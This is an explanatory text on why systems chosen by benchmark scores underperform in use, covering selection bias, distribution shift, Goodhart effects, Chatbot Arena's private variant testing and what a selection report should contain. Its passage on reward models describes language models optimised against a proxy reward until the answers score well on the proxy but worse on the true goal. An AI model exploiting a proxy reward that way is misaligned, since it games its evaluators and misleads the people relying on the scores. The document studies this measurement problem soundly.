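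A team can estimate σ and ν from its data. σ is the typical error when predicting the system's loss from the recorded features, and ν measures how uneven the weights are. The other three quantities concern the missing features. *C_Y* is how much they would improve the prediction of the loss, *C_D* is how much they would help tell the two sets apart, and ρ is how closely those two effects coincide. Because the terms multiply, a missing feature does no harm if it doesn't affect success or is equally common in both sets.

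Without labels from use, the team has to guess those three. One approach is to hide a known feature, measure how strong its effect is, and assume that the missing features are no stronger, though they could be. Lin and colleagues show that the limit reaches GPT-4.1's true performance once the assumed strength is high enough, but any limit that widens as the assumed strength increases will eventually do so. The limit is useful in practice for showing how strong a missing feature would have to be to change a decision.

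### When users and their questions depend on the system

Users react to the system, so the cases in use are not the fixed population assumed so far. If users learn that the system handles hard questions badly, they may stop asking them. In the earlier example, a rise in the share of easy cases from 50% to 70% would lift the score in use from 62% to 70% with the system unchanged. The split would correctly assign the improvement to the mix, but the people with hard questions would be no better off. Recording the number of cases of each kind, as well as their shares, helps because a fall in the number of hard cases would reveal that users had stopped asking hard questions.

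In a conversation, what the user writes next depends on the system's last reply. Logs from one system therefore don't show which inputs a new system would have received, and replaying them tests the new system on conversations it might never have had.

Conversation was also one of the changes in the medical trial that Raman and colleagues reanalysed. How much of the drop it explains depends on whether it is introduced before or after the switch to patient-written descriptions, though the two together account for 31 points in either order. Raman and colleagues therefore use the separate figures only to rank the causes, because a change that causes a large drop in several orders matters whichever order is used.

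Raman and colleagues call the assumptions behind the remaining 30 points outcome assumptions, because they concern what people do with the answers. They distinguish these from task assumptions, such as who writes the question, which a team can check by comparing benchmark items with real conversations. Better benchmark items can't test an outcome assumption. In the trial, users with a model did no better than those without one, and nobody could have learned this from the model's answers alone.

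Another of their examples shows that asking users isn't enough either. Health workers helped by a language model reconsidered their diagnoses, and their notes written with its help were rated more favourably, but they got no better at deciding which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. The help would have looked successful on a benchmark scored by the workers' opinions. To find the effect on testing, the researchers had to observe which patients were tested and whether they needed to be.

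## When the chosen system transfers worse than the others

A distribution gap measured on the winner alone doesn't show whether its rivals would have lost as much. In the earlier example of easy and hard questions, the winner lost 10 points and its rival only 5, because the winner's lead came from easy questions, which were less common in use. Selection and distribution shift together caused the winner's larger drop.

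Some strengths help a system only on questions like the benchmark's. A prompt may suit the way the benchmark's authors phrase their questions, or a developer may have trained a model on data from a public leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena. Choosing the top scorer favours such candidates. Testing on new items from the same source doesn't reveal the problem, because these strengths are real and raise scores on those items too.

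### The three-part gap

Suppose each candidate has one true accuracy on the benchmark's distribution and another in use, and its benchmark score is the first of these plus random noise. If all of these are jointly normal across candidates, the average gap between the winner's selection-set score and its true performance in use is

$$\underbrace{(\mu_D-\mu_{D'})}_{\text{common shift}} \;+\; \underbrace{(1-h^2)\,S}_{\text{selection bias}} \;+\; \underbrace{h^2(1-rq)\,S}_{\text{extra transfer loss}} .$$

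Here μ_D is the candidates' average true accuracy on the benchmark's distribution, and μ_D′ is their average true accuracy in use. *S* is the winner's measured lead over the pool's average score. *h*² is the reliable share of the variance in scores, which is the true variance divided by the sum of the true and noise variances. It is the same ratio as α in the shrinkage formula. *r* is the correlation between candidates' true accuracy on the benchmark and in use, and *q* is the standard deviation of their true accuracy in use divided by its standard deviation on the benchmark.

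The best forecast of the winner's true lead on the benchmark is *h*²*S*, so the rest of its measured lead, (1 − *h*²)*S*, was luck. A candidate that is truly 1 point above average on the benchmark is on average *rq* points above average in use, where *rq* is the slope of a regression of accuracy in use on true benchmark accuracy. Luck on the benchmark items does not affect accuracy in use, so the forecast of the winner's lead in use is *rqh*²*S*. Subtracting this from the measured lead and adding the shift that affects every candidate gives the formula's three parts.

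The letters *h*² and *S* come from animal and plant breeding, where the breeder's equation predicts how much of the selected parents' lead will appear in their offspring. *Adaptation potential of the copepod Eurytemora affinis*, a study of small crustaceans, gives the equation as *R* = *h*²*S*.

Suppose there are 16 candidates, with an average true accuracy of 70% on the benchmark and 64% in use. Suppose also that *r* is 0.5 and that true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points in both places, so *q* is 1. The noise in each benchmark score has a standard deviation of 3 points, about what 230 items would give with independent errors. Then *h*² is 4/(4 + 9) = 0.31, and the expected-maximum formula puts the winner's benchmark score 6.4 points above the pool's mean score on average.

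| | Selection set | Fresh same-source items | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 76.4 | 72.0 | 65.0 |
| Average candidate | 70.0 | 70.0 | 64.0 |
| Winner's lead | 6.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The 11.4-point gap consists of 6.0 points of common shift, 4.4 of selection bias and 1.0 of extra transfer loss. A team with a sealed split would measure an adaptivity gap of 4.4 points and a distribution gap of 7.0, which combines the common shift and the extra transfer loss. Both measurements are correct for the chosen system, but a candidate drawn at random would have lost only 6.0 points to the shift.

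A correlation of 0.5 can arise when benchmark accuracy combines a general ability with a benchmark-only strength that varies just as much between candidates. Benchmark scores don't separate the two, so on average only half of the winner's true lead of 2 points comes from general ability and carries over to use.

The winner is still the best choice in this example, since it averages 65.0% in use and a random candidate averages 64.0%. That holds as long as *r* is positive and the team knows nothing else about the candidates. But the candidate that is best in use would average 67.5%, so choosing on the benchmark gives less than a third of the possible improvement over a random pick.

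If *rq* is above one, the extra transfer loss is negative, meaning the better candidates lose less than the others when the data change. This happened with Recht and colleagues' rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, where the slope of new accuracy against original accuracy was well above one. That slope estimates *rq* because noise was small compared with the differences between models.

### More benchmark items or a few cases from use

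A larger selection set removes selection bias but increases the extra transfer loss, because less noise lets the team select more accurately for benchmark quality, including the part that doesn't carry over to use.

| Items in the selection set | Winner's score | Selection bias | Extra transfer loss | Winner in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 230 | 76.4 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 65.0 |
| About 930 | 74.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 65.4 |
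| Unlimited | 73.5 | 0 | 1.8 | 65.8 |

Quadrupling the benchmark makes the forecast much less biased but the chosen system only 0.4 points better. The larger benchmark also makes selection more precise, which can widen the distribution gap, and a team that sees this might wrongly conclude that use has changed.

Plant breeders face the same choice when they select in one place for planting in another. Staff at the wheat centre CIMMYT test about 9,000 new lines a year at a desert station in Mexico, where they can imitate other climates by controlling irrigation and sowing dates, and send about 50 of them to trials elsewhere. Crespo-Herrera, Crossa and colleagues (2021), in *Target Population of Environments for Wheat Breeding in India*, compared those results with yields at 41 Indian sites. They measured how well selection in Mexico works for India by a ratio that, in the terms used here, reads

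$$\frac{\text{gain in use from choosing on the benchmark}}{\text{gain in use from choosing on cases from use}} = r\,\sqrt{\frac{h^2_{\text{benchmark}}}{h^2_{\text{use}}}} .$$

The ratio assumes equally strict selection in both places. It ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so selecting in Mexico brought an estimated 40% to 90% as much gain as selecting directly in India would have. Crespo-Herrera and colleagues add that a test site should be able to screen many lines cheaply, which is also the main attraction of a benchmark.

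In the example with 16 candidates, the ratio is close to 1 if the alternative is to grade each candidate on 50 cases from use. Scores from those 50 cases are much noisier than scores from 230 benchmark items, but they measure performance in use directly, and the two differences roughly cancel out. With 200 graded cases per candidate, the chosen system would average 65.8% in use, the same as with an unlimited benchmark. The team would then need other cases to estimate how well that system will do.

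### How well rankings carry over

The value of *r* depends on the pool as well as on the benchmark. In the example, general ability and benchmark-only strength each have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If general ability had a standard deviation of 8 points, as it might in a pool of old and new models, *r* would be 0.97 with the same benchmark-only strengths. A high correlation across a whole leaderboard is therefore weak evidence of a high correlation among the last few candidates a team is choosing between.

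Whether the chosen system transfers worse than the others also depends on where it will be used. *Benchmarking the Domain Gap* (2026) compared models that recognise findings in video from swallowed cameras. Rankings on one dataset, Kvasir, carried over to one of two outside datasets but not reliably to the other, and a hospital could not have worked out from the Kvasir results which case applied to it. One model ranked eighth on Kvasir but second on Galar, another of the datasets, so a team that tested only its top five Kvasir models in new conditions would have missed it.

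If the chosen candidate doesn't come first elsewhere, though, that is weak evidence of a low *r*. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports six searches over training settings, each of which chose a setting by accuracy on data like the training data. In five of the six, another setting did better on at least one outside dataset. But with four equally good settings and two outside datasets, the chosen setting would miss first place on at least one dataset 15 times in 16 by chance alone. Several of the differences were also within noise, such as 0.005 and 0.009 on an overlap score that runs from 0 to 1. The chosen learning rate was the best of four when results were averaged over three outside datasets of polyp images.

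The correlation between benchmark scores and scores in use can even be negative. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that image models that did well on familiar combinations of features mostly did badly on new combinations of the same features, and vice versa. Checkpoints chosen by selection rules still scored about 10% below the best checkpoint on the test data. Some of that gap is the winner's curse again, because the researchers identified the best checkpoint by its score on the same test data.

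### The crossed design

A team can measure the three parts by scoring the winner and several other candidates in both places:

1. Freeze the winner, and draw some of the other candidates at random from the full list.
2. Score all of them on the same fresh same-source items.
3. Score all of them on the same random sample of cases from use, by the same rule.
4. Subtract the other candidates' average drop between the two places from the winner's drop.

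In the example, the winner drops by 7.0, from 72.0 to 65.0, and the others drop by 6.0 on average, from 70.0 to 64.0. The others' drop estimates the common shift, and the winner's additional 1.0 estimates its extra transfer loss. Selection bias is still the winner's selection-set score minus its score on the fresh items.

The other candidates need to be drawn at random. The runners-up also had high benchmark scores, so they probably share some of the chosen system's strengths that help only on the benchmark, and comparing it with them would hide part of the loss. The design also doesn't suit conversations, because of the problem with replayed logs described earlier.

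This difference of differences is imprecise because it combines the errors of at least four scores. With 1,000 fresh items, 1,000 graded cases from use, and errors that correlate at 0.6 between candidates, the standard error is 2.7 points with one comparison candidate, 1.6 with five and 1.4 with all fifteen. Adding more than five helps little because most of the remaining error comes from the winner's own two scores. With five, the team has an 80% chance of detecting an extra loss of about 4.5 points. To detect the example's extra loss of 1.0 point with all fifteen, it would need roughly 15,000 fresh items and 15,000 graded cases.

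Even a perfect measurement of one winner's extra loss wouldn't show whether selection tends to cause extra losses. In the example, candidates' true drops vary with a standard deviation of 2 points for reasons unrelated to who won, so one winner's extra loss could easily be anywhere between −2.8 and 4.7 points. The measurement is useful for deciding what to do with that winner, but not for judging the benchmark.

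To judge the benchmark, the team has to estimate *rq* from many candidates. If it knew every candidate's true accuracy on the benchmark and in use, it would need about 27 candidates for an 80% chance of distinguishing a slope of 0.5 from a slope of 1. If it instead had scores on 1,000 items from each setting, with the same correlation between errors, it would need about 40 candidates. That would require 40,000 graded answers from use, which is feasible only if grading is cheap.

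Noise also makes *r* and the slope look lower than they are. Crespo-Herrera and colleagues correct the observed correlation by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two *h*² values. For example, if scores in both places have an *h*² of about 0.65, an observed correlation of 0.32 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.5.

The corrected figure can still be very uncertain. *Effects of Genotype by Environment Interaction on Genetic Gain* reports on red tilapia that breeders selected in ponds and also raised in cages. The correlation between the two environments was 0.90 for harvest weight, with a standard error of 0.10, and 0.70 for survival, with a standard error of 0.61. The survival estimate is therefore compatible with no relationship.

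### When a fitted model makes the choice

Splitting the data removes selection bias when each score is a direct average of measured results, as in the randomised experiments that Berman and colleagues study. But many decisions rest on a fitted model's predictions, because nobody has tried most of the options on most of the cases. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that splitting can fail completely in such cases.

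Their simplest example has one decision, how strong to make a treatment on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the true benefit rises in a straight line from 0 at zero strength to 100 at a strength of 0.99, then drops to 0 at full strength. An analyst has unlimited data from randomly chosen strengths and fits a straight line through zero. This model is misspecified, meaning its form can't match the true relationship, but its typical error is below 6 points. Since the line never turns down, the analyst chooses full strength and expects a benefit of 99.5, but the actual benefit is 0.

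Splitting the data doesn't help, because both halves produce the same line. A model fitted to the second half also predicts 99.5 for full strength, so the check appears to succeed. Collecting more data doesn't help either.

The bias in the estimated benefit is the average residual over the actions that the decision rule picks, where the residual is the model's prediction minus the true average outcome for a given case and action. Splitting makes the random part of the residual independent of the choice, so that part averages zero. Splitting does not remove systematic error, which is the same in both models, and a rule that picks the highest prediction tends to pick actions for which that error is positive.

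A more flexible model can still go wrong, because it needs regularisation, which pulls uncertain estimates towards zero to prevent overfitting. In another example from the same paper, nearly all refugees in the records went to city B and very few to city A. A person's background affects employment equally in both cities, but there is too little data from A to separate an effect in both cities from an effect only in B. Regularisation splits the effect evenly between the two. The model then recommends A for people with a disadvantaged background and predicts a gain from matching people to cities when there is none. Models fitted to separate samples produce nearly the same error.

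Bastani and colleagues tested this on a larger scale with simulated data resembling US refugee resettlement across 43 locations. They made employment depend on the person and on the location but not on the combination, so no assignment could beat a random one when every location was full. The usual method, which evaluates assignments using a model's predictions, still gave estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real programmes range from 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't show that the gains in real programmes are zero, and one of the teams that published those estimates has since developed estimates that don't depend on a model's predictions.

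Such estimates use only the cases in which the historical decision matched the new rule, and weight each case by the inverse of the probability of that decision. They are unbiased if those probabilities are known and the data played no part in choosing the rule. With 43 options, however, they are very noisy because matches are rare. This noise helps explain why the flawed method is common. Bastani and colleagues found 55 relevant papers in the journal *Management Science*, and 53 of them used it.

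In terms of the three-part gap, a prediction from unlimited data has no noise, so *h*² is 1, selection bias is zero, and the whole error is extra transfer loss. An ordinary benchmark has the same weakness if a learned grader scores the answers. If a language model judge overrates long answers, the winner will tend to be a candidate that writes long answers, and the judge will overrate it on fresh items too. To detect this, people need to grade a sample of answers from both the winner and other candidates.

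### Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this happens, two of which require only selection. In a regressional effect, choosing the option that scores highest on the measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. In an extremal effect, selection leads to a region where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds.

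Selection bias is a regressional Goodhart effect in which the measure is the score and the goal is true accuracy on the benchmark. The extra transfer loss in the normal model is also regressional, but there the measure is true accuracy on the benchmark and the goal is performance in use. The common shift isn't a Goodhart effect, because it would also lower the performance of candidates that nobody selected.

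A regressional effect makes the chosen system do worse than its benchmark score suggested, but that system is still the best choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in building agents, calls this the easiest kind of effect to beat, because a Bayesian method such as shrinkage can correct for it. The overview also compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. An extremal effect is harder to foresee because it does not show up in data from ordinary candidates.

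Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways an extremal effect can arise. The model behind the measure may be too simple, so it fits ordinary cases well but fails on extreme ones, as the straight line does in the treatment example. Alternatively, the true relationship may change at some point. In their example, a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can withstand, so its highest readings no longer match the damage.

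The three-part formula can't represent such a change, because it assumes the same *r* and *q* at every score. It can also fail when a few candidates have unusually large strengths that help only on the benchmark. Suppose one of the 16 candidates has an extra 10 points of accuracy on the benchmark but not in use. It would win about 80% of the time, and its average performance in use would be about 64%, no better than a random candidate's. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses this mathematically for a measure that equals the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the Goodhart effect is weak. If very large discrepancies are more common than equally large differences in the goal, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top scorers.

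A team can look for this by including candidates from across the range of scores in the crossed design. If performance in use rises from the lowest scorers to the middle ones but falls among the highest, the formula no longer applies, and the top scorer may be a worse choice than a candidate with a lower score.

### Reward models

The clearest experiments on this come from reward models, which predict how much people will like a language model's answer. Developers use them to train the language model or to pick the best of several answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens as the selection becomes stricter. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences.

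In the simplest version, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it rates highest. As *n* grows, the gold score of the chosen answer first rises and then falls, while the proxy's own score keeps rising. The gold score closely follows

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}} .$$

The quantity under the root is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the chosen answers depart from the language model's usual ones. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that value. If the best of 20 answers gave the highest gold score, the best of about 10,000 would be no better than a single random answer. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then checked that it held up to 60,000. The gold score rose and fell in a similar way when they trained the language model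 against the proxy by reinforcement learning, but the formula had ln *d* in place of the second *d*.

For the regressional part, they derive a ratio of true variance to total variance, the same ratio as *h*². If that were the only effect, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. They therefore attribute the fall in the gold score, and so most of the β term, to an extremal effect, in which strict selection finds answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, and noise that isn't normally distributed could also produce a fall. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data raised the gold scores. The gold model is a stand-in for people, so the results leave out any mismatch between its preferences and theirs.

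Re-scoring the chosen answer with the same proxy would give the same high score, as with the misspecified model, so new labels for the kind of answers that selection now produces are more useful. Gao and colleagues calculate that periodically retraining the proxy on such labels should reduce the loss from the β term but not the regressional loss, though they did not test this.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted well, with another model's judgements used in place of the gold score. A quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well, so the curve's exact shape is less certain than its rise and fall.

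How strict the selection can safely be depends on how much data the proxy was trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The highest gold score that selection could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises that square root by only 40%.

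They explain it with a model in which selection amounts to picking the best of many normal draws from noisy comparisons. If the gold rewards have standard deviation σ, the gain from selection can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The proof bounds the largest of several normal draws in the same way as the √(2 ln *K*) shortcut. Stricter selection raises the first term in the braces, but the gain stops growing once that term passes the second. Because the KL divergence is close to ln *n* − 1, the number of answers worth choosing from should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

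The data support slow growth better than they support this exact formula. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, and the square root fitted better only for the larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues also chose the best *n* for each proxy by its gold score on the same 128 test questions they used to report the peak, so the reported peaks are slightly too high.

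## Reporting a result so that others can tell the causes apart

The methods described so far need facts that only the team has, such as how many candidates it tried and how the winner did on sealed items. Everyone else usually sees only the winning score. If the system later does worse in use, they can't tell whether that score was too high or the cases in use were different. The team can prevent this by writing a short report when it chooses the winner.

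### What each item in the report is for

| Item | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Configuration and scoring rule | Check that a later score measures the same thing |
| Number of candidates, and of rounds in which the team reacted to scores | Estimate the likely selection bias, and judge whether adaptive tuning could have added to it |
| Selection rule | See whether the top score decided the choice, or whether cost or speed also counted |
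| Number of selection items | Calculate the noise in each candidate's score |
| Selection-set score | Calculate the full drop |
| Sealed score with its standard error, for each kind of case | Measure the adaptivity gap, and predict the score for a different mix of cases |
| Fixed comparator's scores on both parts | Check that the two parts are equally hard |
| Source and dates of the items | Compare them with training cutoffs, and look for right answers that have changed since |
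| Expected use, with the share of each kind of case | See whether actual use differs from what the team planned for |

The sealed score matters most, because it is the only item that measures the adaptivity gap directly. The count of candidates should include discarded ones, but it can be approximate. Publishing every candidate's score is better than giving only the count, since readers can then apply shrinkage themselves.

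### A filled-in example

This invented report describes an assistant that answers messages from an insurer's customers.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Named model version, prompt 17, document search on, one attempt per message |
| Scoring rule | Two claims handlers must both accept the answer |
| Candidates | 24, in three rounds of eight; the team read the failures after each round |
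| Selection rule | Highest selection-set score |
| Selection set | 600 items, 81.0% |
| Sealed part | 900 items, scored once, 77.5% (standard error 1.4 points) |
| Sealed part by kind | 85% on 630 messages with one question, 60% on 270 with several |
| Fixed comparator | Last year's assistant: 68.0% on the selection set, 67.2% on the sealed part |
| Items | Unpublished customer emails from January to March 2026, split at random by customer; the model's training data ends in December 2025 |
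| Expected use | Customer emails, 30% of them with several questions |

In September, an analyst grades 500 random cases from use by the same rule and finds that the assistant succeeds on 68%, 13 points below its selection-set score. The adaptivity gap, from the selection-set score to the sealed score, accounts for 3.5 points of the drop (95% interval about ±3). The distribution gap, from the sealed score to the score in use, accounts for the other 9.5 (about ±5).

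Selection alone could explain the 3.5 points. For 24 equally good candidates on 600 items, the formula gives a bias of 3.3 points if their errors are independent and 2.1 points if their errors have a correlation of 0.6. Reading the failures between rounds could have added more bias. The comparator did about equally well on both parts, so there is no sign that the sealed part is harder. Contamination is unlikely because the emails are newer than the model's training data.

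The analyst checks the logs and finds that 55% of messages now contain several questions, compared with the expected 30%. At the sealed success rates, the assistant would score 71.25% on that mix, so the change in mix accounts for 6.25 of the 9.5 points. The other 3.25 points could be due to chance, since their interval extends about 5 points either way.

The analyst now knows that the insurer should compare the candidates again, using more messages that contain several questions. Grading last year's assistant on the same 500 cases would be an easy first step towards the crossed design. If the share of messages with several questions had stayed at 30%, the mix would have explained none of the drop, and the analyst would have looked for changes since March, such as new policy terms.

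### Undisclosed candidates on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of votes, and one with a 17-point lead wins 52%.

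Developers can test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many variants at once and did not have to publish the scores of those they dropped. From January to March 2025, the researchers asked models on the site who had trained them, collecting 5,864 pairs of answers. They counted 10 private variants from Google, 7 from Amazon, and 27 from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models.

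The count is approximate because other companies' models can also call themselves Llama if they are built on Meta's, and because seven of the 27 attributions rest on four answers or fewer. But LMArena's reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, does not dispute the count.

The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that the developer with 27 variants made one model public, which ranked second. According to The Decoder, Meta later acknowledged that it had entered a Llama 4 chatbot optimised for the benchmark, and the ordinary Maverick model did much worse. The two scores belong to different models, so the difference between them is neither selection bias nor distribution shift.

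Variants on Arena are tested by different users with different prompts, unlike candidates on a fixed benchmark, so their errors are nearly independent and similarity between them does little to reduce selection bias. After 1,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 11 points. The best of 27 equally good variants would then score about 22 points too high on average, or about 13 points after 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they could not measure how much selection inflated Meta's result.

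### Luck, real differences and benchmark-specific gains

Singh and colleagues also ran experiments with models from Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and employed most of the team. Their results concern three different effects.

| Experiment | Result | What it shows | Would new votes remove the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model entered twice | 1052 and 1069 | Luck, which becomes selection bias if the developer publishes only the higher score | Yes |
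| Two versions of a larger model | 1059 and 1097 | Probably a real difference, plus luck | Only the luck |
| Training on more Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard rises from 23.5% to 49.9% | A gain on Arena-like prompts | No |

The two entries of the same model scored 17 points apart, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% interval of about 21 points either way, and scores that noisy will differ by 17 points or more over a quarter of the time. LMArena correctly objects that the intervals overlap, so the scores don't indicate different performance. But a developer who publishes only the higher score, 1069, is still reporting good luck.

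The two versions of the larger model differed by 38 points, and nine other models scored between them. Two equally good models would differ by that much only about 3% of the time, so one version is probably better. If so, choosing it is a real improvement. Its score of 1097 may still be too high, because luck may also have raised it.

In the training experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of training data that came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts, using a language model to judge its answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. On MMLU, the broad knowledge test, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, in the same order.

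Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific to Arena. Their evidence is limited because a multiple-choice test might not detect better answers to everyday requests. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses no human votes and doesn't represent Arena. The researchers cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena rankings, but a correlation across many models is weak evidence about three versions of one model. The experiment is therefore evidence of a gain on Arena-like prompts as scored by the judge, but it doesn't show how large the gain would be with real voters or how much would carry over to other uses.

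### How large the inflation could be

Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of private testing. Their revised paper still gives the gain in the best score as about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary box, and as about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. These can't both describe the same simulation, because the best of 20 should gain more than the best of 10. A gain of 100 points from 10 equally noisy and varied entries implies a standard deviation of about 65 points in their scores, while a gain of 50 from 20 implies only about 27.

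The site's technical objection, *Feedback on Figure 7*, is that the original simulation combined luck with real differences between variants. The same distinction applies to the lower figure. If each of the 20 variants had 1,000 votes, noise would make up about a sixth of the variance in their scores, so only about 8 of the 50 points would be selection bias. The rest would come from finding a better model.

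LMArena ran its own simulation of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes and found a bias of about 11 points. The formula for equally good candidates gives about 14 points if every vote picks a winner, so LMArena's figure is plausible. Fewer votes would make the bias larger.

### Whether votes after release remove the bias

LMArena argues that selection bias quickly disappears because users keep voting on the released model. Those votes serve as fresh same-source items, so a score based only on them has no selection bias. If the site combines them with the earlier votes, some of the bias remains:

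$$\text{remaining bias} \approx \text{initial bias} \times \frac{n_{\text{before}}}{n_{\text{before}}+n_{\text{after}}}.$$

Here the two *n* terms are the numbers of votes before and after release. With LMArena's figures, an initial bias of 11 points after 3,000 votes would still be 6.6 points after 2,000 new votes, and reducing it to 1 point would take 30,000 new votes. LMArena is right about the eventual result, but the bias can last through the period when a new model gets the most attention.

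New votes don't remove an advantage that a model has only on Arena-like prompts, because the votes come from the same kind of users. Some prompts also repeat. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received through Arena in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. A developer with access to the earlier prompts could have trained on them.

LMArena also argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. This is a fair defence of private testing, but a developer can test privately and still report the number of variants, which readers need to estimate the bias in the published score.

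### What the site has changed

LMArena points out that its testing policy was public from March 2024. The policy described how developers could test unreleased models anonymously (LMSYS, 2024, as the operators were then called). In its reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly that all developers may test several variants. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release.

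LMArena's (2025) policy of 8 September included the explicit permission and extended the warning to every model first tested anonymously, regardless of the number of variants. But it required only "enough fresh votes" rather than 2,000. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that the "preliminary" tag appeared ten days later. The site also added a rule against switching models. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy of 30 April, requires a developer that releases a model early on Arena to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical.

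As of October 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several variants and withdraw any of them before release. Arena shares those results privately, and the policy doesn't require anyone to publish the number of variants. It also doesn't specify whether pre-release votes stop counting once the tag is removed.

Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. Publishing only the number of variants and their vote counts would reveal less about unreleased products and still let readers estimate the bias. Separate scores for votes before and after release would let them measure it. Arena can already restrict scores by date. In July 2026, it limited one model's scores on four leaderboards to votes from 1 July on, though the changelog gives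 no reason.

Even with separate scores, readers would need to know when the prompts changed. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from a new source, whose prompts tend to be longer, harder and more often about coding. A model's score could change at that point without any selection bias.

Dates also matter when comparing old and new models. Singh and colleagues found that the share of Arena prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that Arena has stopped testing keeps a score based on older prompts. Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models but officially listed only 47 as retired. In its current policy, Arena promises to publish a list of all models it retires from these comparisons.

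### Tuning openly on the test set

A team with little data may prefer to tune on its whole test set and report that it did so, rather than hold out some of the items. Fregonara and colleagues' results support this choice when the test set is large. With 30 equally good settings, 90% accuracy and independent errors, selection bias raises the best setting's score by about 0.6 points on a test set of 10,000 items and 2.7 points on one of 500.

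That may be acceptable, depending on the claim. A bias of 2.7 points might not overturn a 10-point improvement, but it could account for all of a 2-point one. The report must also state how many settings the team tried and whether it reacted to earlier scores. Comparing the result with a rival system chosen on separate validation data would still be unfair, because only the team's score would contain selection bias.

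### Reporting the winner or the tuning procedure

A company that will deploy one system needs that system's sealed score, while a researcher who claims a better way to write prompts needs results from repeated runs.

Suppose the insurer repeats its whole search five times and the winners average 76% on new items, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Its own assistant still has an estimated accuracy of 77.5%, but another company that copies the search should expect about 76%.

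Leaderboards often make it easy to confuse these two questions. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a family of models with a lower average score overtook a stronger family because its developer entered several variants and published the best, while the stronger family's developer entered only one. The ranking is wrong if the winning variant was just lucky. If that variant is better than the stronger family's entry, the ranking of those two models is right, but it doesn't show that the winning developer's methods are better.

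### Paying for new sealed items

A team can use sealed items only once, so frequent releases require a lot of grading. If the insurer released a new version every month and sealed 900 new items each time, it would have to grade 10,800 sealed items a year. It can recover part of that effort by moving the used items into the next selection set, which also makes the next choice more reliable.

The insurer could instead reuse the same 900 items and report how often it has done so. If it scored 12 equally good versions on them, the highest score would be about 2.3 points too high if the versions' errors were independent, or 1.4 points if the errors had a correlation of 0.6. If the team used those scores to build the next version, the report should describe the items as a selection set.
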